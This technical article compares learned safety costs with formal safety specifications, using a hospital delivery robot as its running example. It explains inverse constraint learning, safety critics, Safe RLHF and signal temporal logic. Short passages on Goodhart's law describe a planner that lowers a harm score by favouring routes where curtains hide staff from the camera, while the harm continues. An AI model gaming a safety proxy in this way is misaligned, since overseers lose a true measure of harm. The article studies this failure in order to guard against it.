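# Learned safety costs compared with formally written safety specifications

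## The two approaches and what it means to fail gracefully

A safety cost is a function that assigns a number to a state, action or output of an AI system. The number is higher when the harm is greater, and the system has to keep it low. Engineers can create a learned safety cost by fitting this function to recordings of people doing a task safely, labels on dangerous moments, or comparisons between two courses of action. Alternatively, they can write a formal safety specification, which states acceptable behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning so that a machine can check it. Designers can rarely list in advance everything that would count as harm, so either approach will be wrong in some cases, and the two tend to go wrong in different ways.

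### A delivery robot in a hospital

HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses wheeled robots to carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to a trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. The designers of such a robot can easily state the rule "do not hit people", but its other requirements are harder to state.

Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* that a robot could harm a patient without touching anybody, by interrupting a team treating a heart attack or a stroke. Riek, a co-author, notes in separate work that emergency staff are already interrupted as often as once every six minutes, and that interruptions raise the risk of error. In a co-design study, *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), participants observed that the aisles narrow when gurneys line the halls,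 and one asked whether a robot could cope with wet shower areas. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots by Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), also raises privacy concerns, which it connects with robots that communicate more and more.

If the designers take the formal route, they might specify that at every moment the robot is either more than half a metre from the nearest object or standing still. This translates directly into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always or eventually. A verifier, a procedure that proves (or bounds the probability) that a system meets its specification, can then test the rule against a world model, which predicts the effects of the robot's actions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual output as a yes or a no, with a no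 typically accompanied by a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the rule. The paper gives minimum distance for a self-driving car as an example of a property that is easy to state. It is easy partly because it covers any object, so nobody has to define a person. However, a robot that blocks the door of a resuscitation room by standing still also satisfies the rule.

On the learned route, nurses and porters might steer the robot by remote control for some weeks while it records their choices. They hang back from a crowded bedside and take the long way round when a gurney is coming, without explaining why. An algorithm then infers the constraints they obeyed from these demonstrations and a known or assumed reward, a method called inverse constraint learning. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the inferred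 constraints rule out behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided. The learned cost can therefore cover interruption even though nobody wrote a rule about it. But if the staff never drove the robot into the showers, the learned cost of a wet floor is a guess.

### The constrained decision problem

Both routes can feed the same piece of mathematics. At each step the robot is in a state s (its position, speed and load, and what surrounds it) and takes an action a. A reward, r(s, a), scores progress on the task. A policy, π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. A constraint is a condition that the policy must respect however much reward is on offer, and here the safety cost c(s, a) supplies it. The constrained decision problem is:

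maximise over π: E[Σ r(s, a)], subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

The sums run over one whole delivery, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and d is a limit the designers set. Qadri and colleagues write the same problem in continuous time, with an integral in place of each sum.

Suppose c is 1 when the robot interrupts a treatment and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.01, the policy can cause at most one interruption per hundred deliveries on average. With d = 0, it can cause none, which comes closest to a yes-or-no specification. Because the limit applies to an average, it treats a hundred small harms the same as one large harm with the same total. How much a large harm counts relative to a small one depends only on the values c assigns to them.

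A simpler method is to drop the limit and subtract the cost from the reward, as SafeDQN, the navigation system that Taylor and colleagues built, does. On a grid map of a simulated emergency department, the robot earns 1 for reaching its goal. It loses 0.04 for an ordinary step, 0.15 for a step into the area of a mildly ill patient and 0.30 for a step into the area of a severely ill patient. Entering one severely ill patient's square therefore loses 0.26 more than an ordinary step, as much as six and a half ordinary steps. If later rewards are not discounted, the robot scores higher by driving through the team than by taking a detour of eight extra steps. A constraint with d = 0 prevents this trade-off, since the robot may not interrupt the team however much distance it would save.

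The cost must also mark the right states. Control engineers distinguish the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, from the unsafe set, the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. The unsafe set, also called the backward reachable tube, contains the failure set. More precisely, Qadri and colleagues define a state as safe if some policy starting there keeps the system out of the failure set forever, even against the worst disturbance the model allows, and unsafe otherwise.

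A robot's stopping distance shows why the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set matters. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.125 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). If a heavy cart halves the braking rate, it needs 2.25 metres. The failure set is the same because the patient in the robot's path has not moved, but unless the robot can swerve, the unsafe set now reaches more than a metre further up the corridor. A half-metre rule that doesn't depend on speed applies too late with or without the cart. The same authors prove that a learner cannot distinguish the two sets using safe demonstrations alone.

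### Plain English and mixed systems

A rule in plain English is written but not formal. A hospital could give the rule "Stay out of the way of clinical staff" to a robot whose planner is a language model, but what the rule forbids in practice would then depend on that model's training. Such a rule can suffer from both the drafter's omissions and errors in what the model learned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if it worked. It puts natural-language rules that a black-box system interprets below hand-written formal rules for limited properties.

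Many real systems mix the two approaches, so the comparison is often between two parts of one system. In SafeDQN, people set the penalties by hand, while a neural network learned which moves lead to good results. Some specifications higher up Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking use logic at the top level, with neural networks underneath that connect words such as "person" to sensor data. Seshia and colleagues recommend specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a likely formal specification from recorded behaviour. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines and the guaranteed safe AI programme also leave room for both written and learned parts.

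### How a statement of harm can be incomplete

An omitted harm is one that the designers left out of the specification or that never appeared in the training data. In January 2026, a food delivery robot and an ambulance collided in Hollywood. No one was injured, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026), but the patient on board needed a second ambulance to finish the journey. Whatever rules the robot actually followed, neither the collision nor the patient's transfer would have violated a rule against hitting people.

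Vagueness is a different problem, where the word exists but people disagree about what it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases in which it is controversial whether anyone has been harmed. An artist in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* recalled a campus robot that blocked a narrow pavement and forced a step onto the grass. Most people would call that a nuisance. A West Hollywood resident with poor balance told CBS News that a robot had got stuck on her steep street and she could not get around it, which is much closer to harm. A formal specification has to draw a line somewhere between the two cases. A learned cost reflects its labellers' mix of opinions, and more labels of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

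Then there are proxies, measurable quantities that designers use in place of a harm that is hard to define. A robot cannot see how ill a patient is. Taylor and colleagues therefore relied on two observations about emergency care: severely ill patients tend to have more staff around them, and those staff tend to move faster. Their acuity score, an estimate of how severe the illness is, is

AS = v × P / (1 + T)

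where v is the average motion in a video of the bedside, P the largest number of people in view and T the number of patients under treatment in the department. The proxy is sensible, and it is also easy to see where it parts from the thing it stands for. Two clinicians quietly examining a stroke patient produce a low score. So does a busy night: with eleven patients in the department instead of five, the same team moving in the same way scores half as much.

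The simulation could not have exposed either problem. Across four maps, SafeDQN averaged at most 0.3 penalties per run for entering the areas of severely ill patients, compared with up to 1.5 for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. But the labels of mild and severe illness came from a pedestrian detector that counted the people in each of 689 online videos. The result is good evidence that the robot avoids crowded bedsides. The test had no independent measure of illness, so it could not show whether the robot avoids the sickest patients.

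Optimisation widens the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track people's judgements of harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking them once a system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A planner that searches for routes with low acuity scores can find them by keeping away from very sick patients, but also by favouring routes on which curtains hide the staff from the camera.

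Accidents can also happen because a robot misreads its surroundings. In Tallinn, a delivery robot entered a junction against a red light and a bus braked hard to avoid it. Up to nine standing passengers fell and were hurt, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). The case looks like an omitted harm because the robot struck no pedestrian, but the manufacturer, Starship Technologies, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and that a light sensor was not working properly, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. If that is right, the robot misread the light, and a perfect rule about red lights would not have helped. The company also said its robots had crossed that junction more than 4,000 times without trouble.

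### Graceful failure

Engineers have long used "graceful degradation" to describe systems that lose only some of their function when a part breaks. When a car's power steering fails, for example, the wheel becomes harder to turn, but the driver can still steer. The same idea applies when the broken part is the statement of harm. Among other designs, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a self-driving car that meets a full specification in the situations its designers modelled. Monitors check whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and when they don't, a backup system keeps to a smaller core specification.

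Five questions decide how gracefully a safety mechanism fails:

1. Which way does it err, towards caution or towards harm?
2. How much harm follows from a small gap in the statement?
3. Does the failure show?
4. How cheaply can people repair it?
5. Does it hold when a strong optimiser pushes against it?

Erring towards caution is usually better, but a mechanism that is too cautious can fail at its task and may not stay in place for long. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied robots that hauled carts through the basement of a Danish hospital and stopped whenever they sensed a person or an object too close. Staff left boxes in the corridors, and a robot that could not get past one would wait, sometimes while its battery ran down. Eight of the 16 kitchen staff did some of the robots' work themselves.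 Frustrated workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The trade-off is more serious in an emergency department, where a robot that stops to avoid a collision may block a gurney.

The size of a gap in a written specification is a poor guide to the harm it allows. If the designers set the minimum distance at 40 centimetres instead of the correct 50, staff may have a few more near misses, but if they omit one clause about keeping clear of resuscitation rooms, a patient may die. For a learned cost, the corresponding gap is often distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use.

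Everyone can see when a robot has failed by stopping in a corridor, but an interrupted treatment may not appear in the robot's records, especially if the cost function didn't penalize it. Even visible failures can be hard to interpret. The Danish kitchen staff could follow the robots' positions on a tablet but not what the robots were doing, and when one stopped, they could not be sure whether a technical fault or a porter had caused it.

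To repair a formal specification that omits a harm, developers write the missing clause and rerun the verifier, provided a formal language can express that harm. To repair a learned cost, they collect new demonstrations or labels, retrain the function, and check that it has not got worse elsewhere. They may also have to repeat this work at every site. Results from one deployment do not carry over directly to a hospital with a different workflow and resources, according to *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), and there is little reason to expect safety costs or distance rules to transfer any better.

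Under stronger optimisation, a definition of harm that works well enough for a weak planner can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system is a strong planner. SafeDQN chooses among four moves on a small grid, so it has few ways to exploit gaps in the definition. A planner that can reroute a whole fleet, open doors and reschedule deliveries has many more ways to keep the harm score low while the harm continues.

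## How a safety cost is learned from demonstrations and feedback

When nurses steer a delivery robot by remote control, the recording shows only behaviour they considered acceptable, with no examples of the harm they were avoiding. To infer a prohibition, an algorithm must therefore predict what the nurses would have done if everything had been allowed, and use the differences between that prediction and the recording as evidence. Inverse constraint learning can make this comparison with probabilities, as a game between two learners, or with the calculus of optimal paths. Designers can instead fit a safety cost directly to people's judgements if they have some failures for people to judge.

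### Finding the most likely constraint

The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses a set of demonstrations, a reward, and a model of the environment with a finite number of states and actions. The model leaves out the constraints. For example, a generic model of a car might include speeds of up to 500 km/h even though the road has a limit of 100 km/h. The method produces a list of forbidden states, actions or features, where a feature is any measured property of a step, such as "the floor is wet".

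The method assumes that experts favour routes with a higher reward but do not always take the best one. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a route ξ, the probability that the expert takes it is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes. Forbidding something removes routes from that sum, so Z shrinks and every remaining route becomes more probable. For N independent demonstrations D and a constraint C, the likelihood is

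P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N

if every demonstration respects C, and zero if even one breaks it. The constraint cannot change the rewards in the numerator. The best constraint is therefore the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out a demonstration. It removes as much as it can of the behaviour that the model predicted and the expert never showed.

Suppose the hospital robot can travel from the pharmacy to a ward by four routes, and the staff demonstrate the trip ten times.

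| Route | Probability without constraints | Demonstrations | Likelihood if forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the resuscitation area | 0.6 | 0 | about 9,500 times higher |
| Main corridor | 0.299 | 7 | zero |
| Back corridor | 0.1 | 3 | zero |
| Through the showers | 0.001 | 0 | about 1.01 times higher |

Forbidding the resuscitation route leaves 0.4 of the probability, so each remaining route becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely. Over ten demonstrations, the likelihood rises by a factor of 2.5^10, or about 9,500. Forbidding the shower route raises the likelihood by a factor of only 1/0.999 per demonstration, or about 1.01 over all ten.

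These factors reflect how likely ten trips would be to miss each route by luck if it were allowed. That chance is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 9,500, for the resuscitation route and 99% for the shower route. The shower route is long (under the formula, its reward is about 6.4 lower than that of the best route), so the staff would have avoided it whether or not the wet floor was dangerous. The method therefore finds harms on routes the expert would otherwise be likely to take, but misses those the expert had no reason to approach.

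Additional demonstrations help very slowly. Once the algorithm has forbidden the resuscitation route, each further trip that avoids the showers multiplies the evidence against them by 0.4/0.399, or about 1.0025. It would take roughly 3,700 such trips to match the evidence that ten trips gave against the resuscitation route.

Even that evidence would not lead the algorithm to forbid the showers, because of its stopping rule. The algorithm adds one constraint at a time, always forbidding the state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability. This greedy search is quick and removes at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same number of constraints would remove. It stops when a new constraint no longer improves the fit by more than a threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of the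 demonstrations with the predicted one, and use a threshold of 0.1 in their main examples. Forbidding the resuscitation route improves the fit by 0.92, but forbidding the showers next would improve it by only 0.0025, so the algorithm leaves them open. The divergence depends on the proportion of trips that take each route, not on the number of trips, so 3,700 demonstrations with the same proportions would give the same result.

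Removing the stopping rule would cause the opposite problem, because if the algorithm may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything the expert did not do. A low threshold produces more false constraints, especially with few demonstrations, while a high one leaves more real constraints undiscovered. In Scobee and Sastry's grid world, the algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move up and to the left because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely have chosen it even if it were allowed.

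A single bad demonstration can also rule out a correct constraint. If one hurried nurse had driven through the resuscitation area once, the constraint against it would have had a likelihood of zero, however many colleagues had gone round. The formula is exact only when actions have predictable effects. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the same likelihood. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes later methods that cover continuous states and random outcomes.

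### A game between a policy and a constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) replaces the probability model with a game. One player chooses a policy to earn reward, and the other chooses a cost function that penalises whatever the policy does and the expert does not. The method again takes the reward and the demonstrations as inputs, along with a class of candidate cost functions, F, which is assumed to contain the true constraint. It produces a cost function that designers can reuse to train other policies.

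Write J(π, f) for the expected total of a function f over one run of policy π, and π_E for the expert's policy. The inner problem, which the policy player solves, is the constrained decision problem with the current guess c as the safety cost:

maximise over π: J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c)

The limit is the expert's own cost under the guess, so the policy has to be at least as safe as the expert by that measure. The outer problem, which the constraint player solves, looks back over all the policies π₁, π₂, … found so far:

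maximise over c in F: Σ [J(π_i, c) − J(π_E, c)]

In practice, the algorithm also subtracts a regularising term that keeps the guess from changing too much between rounds. Qadri and colleagues note that the outer step amounts to training a classifier to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm cannot handle the limit in the inner problem directly. Kim and colleagues therefore put a price, λ, on the cost and train the policy on r − λc. After each round of training they adjust the price:

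λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J(π, c) − d))

where d is the limit and η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy has room to spare.

On the four hospital routes, the first guess assigns no cost to anything, so the policy drives straight through the resuscitation area. The constraint player then places a cost there. In the next round the policy switches to the main corridor, which the staff also use, so little remains to penalise. The policy never goes near the showers, so a cost on the wet floor would not help distinguish it from the expert.

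Entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness that many reinforcement learning algorithms add, can reverse this outcome. It makes the policy visit every reachable state at least occasionally, so the constraint player gains by penalising every state that the expert never visited. Those states include the showers, but also any dry, empty corridor that the staff happened not to use. Kim and colleagues describe such overly conservative constraints as a potential failure of learning from a single task. Whether a learned safety cost is too strict or too lenient can thus depend on a training setting unrelated to safety.

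They propose collecting demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards but the same constraint. If the staff deliver to ten wards instead of one, some of those trips will use the empty corridor and show that it is safe. In a simulated maze with ten destinations, a constraint learned from one destination contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while data from all ten roughly recovered the real walls. Varied tasks also help the algorithm detect harms it would otherwise miss. If one delivery starts right beside the showers, the shortest route crosses the wet floor, so the expert's detour is evidence that the wet floor is unsafe.

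For a single task, the method guarantees that at least one of the cost functions the game produces leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert. That policy's true safety cost exceeds the expert's by no more than an error that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. This holds even if the demonstrations are not optimal. However, the guarantee is relative to the expert, so if the nurses interrupt one treatment in every hundred trips, a policy that does the same satisfies it.

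Recovering the true constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues show that it would take as many suitably different, optimal expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. A small map of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves would require 1,600 policies. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal and offer a weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks, the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks drawn from the same distribution. This guarantee doesn't cover a new wing or a new kind of delivery.

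A more cautious alternative, which Kim and colleagues attribute to David Lindner and colleagues, treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allows the learner only mixtures of the demonstrated trips. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know the expert's reward. But the robot can then do little except replay what the staff did, and it may perform very badly on a new task.

### Inferring constraints from what the expert gives up

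If a path is optimal, no small change that the constraints allow can increase its reward. So if a slightly different path would have earned more reward and a competent expert did not take it, a constraint must have ruled it out. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem must normally satisfy, express this idea precisely.

Suppose the expert picks a path x to maximise a known reward r(x), subject to an unknown constraint g(x) ≤ 0. Leaving out the equations of motion, the conditions are:

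- g(x) ≤ 0: the path respects the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0: the constraint can only push the path back towards the permitted side.
- λ × g(x) = 0: it pushes only where the path touches the boundary.
- ∇r(x) = λ∇g(x): wherever the reward pulls the path towards a better position, the constraint pushes back with equal strength.

Normally an engineer knows g and solves for x. Here the learner knows x from the demonstration and solves for g and λ.

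For example, let y be the distance in metres at which the robot passes a bed. Suppose the shortest line would pass at 0.4 metres, the reward is −(y − 0.4)², and the staff pass at 1.2 metres. There, moving closer would raise the reward at a rate of 1.6 per metre. If the unknown rule is a minimum distance b, so that g = b − y, the last condition gives λ = 1.6. Because λ is positive, the path must be touching the boundary, so a single pass is enough to show that b is 1.2. In a wide ward where the shortest line runs 3 metres from the nearest bed, the staff would follow that line, λ could be zero, and the pass would show only that 3 metres is acceptable.

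*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) turns this reasoning into an automatic test. For each moment of a demonstration, a small optimisation problem checks whether the known constraints alone could explain the expert's behaviour. If they could not, the unknown constraint must be active there. The conditions also give the direction the boundary faces at that point. The method then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, to these points. A planner can use this model to find paths that are safe with a chosen probability. Much as in the four-route example, the test cannot distinguish a path along the boundary from a path through open space where crossing the boundary would have gained the expert nothing.

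*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes an earlier method that assumes the constraint has a known form, such as a set of boxes, and searches for every set of dimensions that fits the demonstrations. The method labels a state guaranteed safe if every such set marks it as safe, and guaranteed unsafe if every set marks it as unsafe. Otherwise it labels the state uncertain, and a planner can avoid it. The showers would most likely be labeled uncertain, which is more useful than giving them a low cost.

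These guarantees hold only if the designers chose the right form and the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. The 2020 paper also tests the method on human demonstrations that are not locally optimal. In five virtual reality recordings, a robot bartender served a drink without coming too close to the customer or making large sweeping movements, which people can perceive as aggressive. The algorithm estimated 15 limits, including the personal space around the customer, in about 17 seconds. With demonstrations like these, there is no proof that the states marked as safe are safe, although in practice the results tended to err towards caution.

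This approach learns a lot from each demonstration, so it needs little data. It is still in use, for example in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025). It usually requires exact equations for how the system moves and a simple description of the constraint. The game form and its relatives can work with a simulator and a neural network instead, but during training they usually have to try policies that may break the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes this trade-off and proposes a hybrid that tries the tempting alternatives inside a learned world model.

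### Learning from labelled failures

All of these methods have to work out what is forbidden from what is missing. If designers can record failures, they can train a safety critic, a learned function that predicts future safety cost or the chance of later failure from the present state and action. Its inputs are runs of the system, some of which end badly, with a label on each failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains such a critic with dynamic programming, which works out the risk at one step from the risk at the next. In its simplest form, the relationship is

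Q(s, a) = p + (1 − p) × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where p is the chance that action a leads to failure immediately, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Training adjusts Q until the two sides agree across the recorded data.

Suppose the robot is about to enter a busy crossing. There is a 2% chance that it hits a cart at once and, if it gets through, a 5% chance that it fails later. The critic should output 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. The controller permits an action only if its value is below a threshold, so the robot could enter with a threshold of 0.1 but not 0.05. The critic's output can rise before any harm occurs because the risk of a later collision is included in the values of the steps that lead up to it.

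The estimated risk also depends on the policy that chooses the next action a′. A robot that brakes early after the crossing faces less risk than one that speeds up. If the policy changes, a critic trained on the old one may give the wrong risk for the same state and action.

The main weakness is again that the critic may underestimate the chance of failure in situations the data do not cover, such as the wet floor of the showers. *Learning to be Safe* names such queries as a problem for future work. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains the critic to overestimate the chance of failure. If the critic gives 0.12 instead of 0.069 at the crossing, a threshold of 0.1 stops the robot. This makes errors more likely to be on the cautious side but, as the paper acknowledges, it only reduces the probability of failure and cannot rule it out.

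A critic also needs failures to learn from. If trained only on safe runs, it could fit its data perfectly by predicting zero risk everywhere. Engineers can repeatedly crash a simulated robot, but an interrupted resuscitation is much harder to simulate, and they could not ethically stage one with a real patient. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, because a critic whose labels record only collisions will learn nothing about interruptions.

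### Learning from comparisons

Harmful examples are much easier to collect from a language model, because it can write a dangerous answer in a laboratory without anyone acting on it. Developers usually train on people's opinions of such answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to produce the kind the annotators prefer. But a single ranking mixes helpfulness with harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator who must choose one has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

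In Safe RLHF, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and label each one safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, C, which is the learned safety cost.

If a is the more harmful answer in a pair and b the less harmful one, the cost model's loss for that pair, which training tries to minimise, is

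L = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a × C(a)) − log σ(s_b × C(b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term is the pairwise loss, which is small when the cost of a is well above the cost of b. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

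The labels are necessary because comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Suppose annotators label answer a harmful and answer b harmless. Costs of 3 and 1 fit the ranking as well as costs of 1 and −1, with a pairwise loss of 0.13 for each pair. But the first pair gives the harmless answer a positive cost, which marks it as harmful. Adding the label terms raises the total loss to 1.49 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. Without a meaningful zero, the designers would have no natural place to set a limit on cost.

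They then train the language model to earn reward while keeping the cost within a limit d. The training objective is a Lagrangian, a single formula that combines the goal and the constraint:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[R − λ × (C − d)]

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective in this form, while Dai and colleagues give d the opposite sign. As in the game between policy and constraint, λ is the weight on cost, and it rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose the limit d is 0 and the model can give a full answer with reward 5 and cost 2, or a cautious one with reward 2 and cost −1. At λ = 1, both answers score 3. At λ = 2, the full answer scores 1 and the cautious one scores 4, so training favours the cautious answer. If developers fixed λ in advance, they would have to guess the right weight.

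Dai and colleagues first state the goal that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every answer, they limit the average cost instead. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, which satisfies a limit of zero. A lower limit leaves more margin but still allows offsetting. Later methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

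One clear advantage of feedback over demonstrations is that developers can look for harms that ordinary use would rarely reveal. Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, then added those prompts to the next round of training. In the hospital, this would be like deliberately sending the robot into the showers to test how it behaves.

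### What the designers still have to supply

When a safety cost is learned, designers no longer write the constraint itself, but they still have to make and write down several other choices that determine what the constraint can be.

Methods that learn from demonstrations depend most on the assumed reward, because they treat any reward that the expert passes up as a sign of a constraint. If the designers assume that porters want the fastest route, but the porters avoid one corridor because its lift is unreliable, the algorithm may learn that the corridor is dangerous. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods take the reward as known because many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations. In one example in the 2020 paper by Chou and colleagues, the learner allowed for the possibility that the demonstrator wanted a longer path. The recorded detours could then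 be explained without an obstacle, and the method could not identify any state as safe or unsafe.

Designers can sometimes measure the reward separately. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people crossing an empty floor to learn how they walk without obstacles. They then analysed recordings of people walking around an obstacle on the same floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that did not exist. A hospital could similarly record routes through a ward before it opens, although staff may also drive differently for other reasons when no patients are around.

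The designers also choose the features, the properties of the situation that the cost function can depend on. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway, where the safe distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. If the data contain no information about the weather, the learned distance cannot differ between sunshine and ice. In the hospital, a cost function that receives only the robot's position cannot distinguish a bedside where a team is treating a stroke from the same bedside an hour later. A narrow choice of features can help if it is correct. Kim and colleagues recovered the true speed limit in a simulation after restricting the learned constraint to a linear function of speed, but they had to specify in advance which quantity mattered.

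The class of functions determines how the learner fills the gaps between observations. If the forbidden region must be a box, two unsafe points at opposite corners imply that everything between them is unsafe. The learner can then generalise from very little data, but it will be wrong wherever the real region has a different shape. A neural network can represent almost any shape, but if it is trained on too few tasks, it can treat safe states as forbidden. The guarantee by Kim and colleagues holds only if the class contains the true constraint, and designers cannot check this without already knowing the constraint.

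Finally, the designers choose the experts and what those experts see. Night porters who rarely meet an emergency will provide little evidence about resuscitation areas, however carefully they drive. In feedback methods, the annotators' instructions are a short written specification. In Safe RLHF, an answer whose only harm lies outside the 14 categories is labelled "safe". Even if the annotators rank it as the more harmful of two answers, the label term pushes its cost below zero. The written list causes this omission, and collecting more labels under the same instructions would reinforce it.

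## How a formal safety specification is written and enforced

Annotators who label answers under a written list of harms still have to interpret each item. With a formal specification, the designers settle the interpretation beforehand, because a program will do the checking. Suppose the hospital's engineers start from the sentence "the robot must not endanger people". They have to choose quantities the robot can measure, set thresholds, write a formula and state their assumptions about the ward. Then they check the robot against the formula and enforce it.

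### From a sentence to a formula

No sensor measures danger, so the engineers might choose the distance to the nearest person, which a laser scanner can estimate. They then need a threshold. Nothing changes abruptly at 0.5 metres, but the number has to leave room for sensor errors and sudden steps without closing every corridor to the robot. They also decide how far ahead the rule should look, and choose 10 seconds. The sentence has become: at every moment in the next 10 seconds, the distance to the nearest person exceeds 0.5 metres. In symbols, with d for the distance, this is

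G[0,10] (d > 0.5)

G stands for "globally", meaning "at every moment", and the brackets give the period in seconds. The formula belongs to signal temporal logic, which deals with measured quantities and clock time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, also describe the older linear temporal logic, whose building blocks are statements that are simply true or false, such as "the robot is in the lab". Both add a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if". F means "eventually", and U means "until". The rule that the robot must clear a doorway within 30 seconds of an emergency call is

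G (call ⇒ F[0,30] clear)

Hospitals already have documents close to this form. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating clinical pathways, the written plans for a patient's care, into signal temporal logic for a ward robot to check. In the paper's example, a patient's blood pressure must stay between 110 and 140 at each scheduled measurement, and must drop within one to three hours of each dose of medication. Some requirements fit the logic poorly, such as the plan's five measurements a day, which the design handles with a separate counter. The robot evaluates the specification but cannot write or change it, so clinicians keep control of the rules. The design is conceptual, and nobody has yet deployed it.

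### Robustness

Signal temporal logic can also express how well a path satisfies a formula. Suppose the robot's planned path takes it to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 metres from the nearest person at three successive moments. The rule has to hold at all of them, so its robustness is the smallest margin along the path:

ρ = min(1.2 − 0.5, 0.8 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.5) = 0.1 metres

For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. If the result is positive, the path satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the path violates it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this property as a theorem.

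Robustness also determines how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If each of the three distances is wrong by less than 0.1 metres, the path still satisfies the rule at those moments, but it may not do so between them. If the measurements are several seconds apart, a patient could step towards the robot and back without affecting the result, so the engineers have to sample often or allow for movement between samples.

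Taking the minimum discards some information, so a robot that passes one patient at 0.6 metres gets the same score as one that follows a patient at that distance for the full 10 seconds. Scores for different rules can also be hard to compare. Franchini and colleagues use robustness to rank alerts by severity. In their illustrative trace, a blood pressure of 152 scores −12 because it is 12 above the limit, and a measurement cut short by a device fault scores −21. The lower score does not mean the fault is more serious unless the designers put both rules on a common scale.

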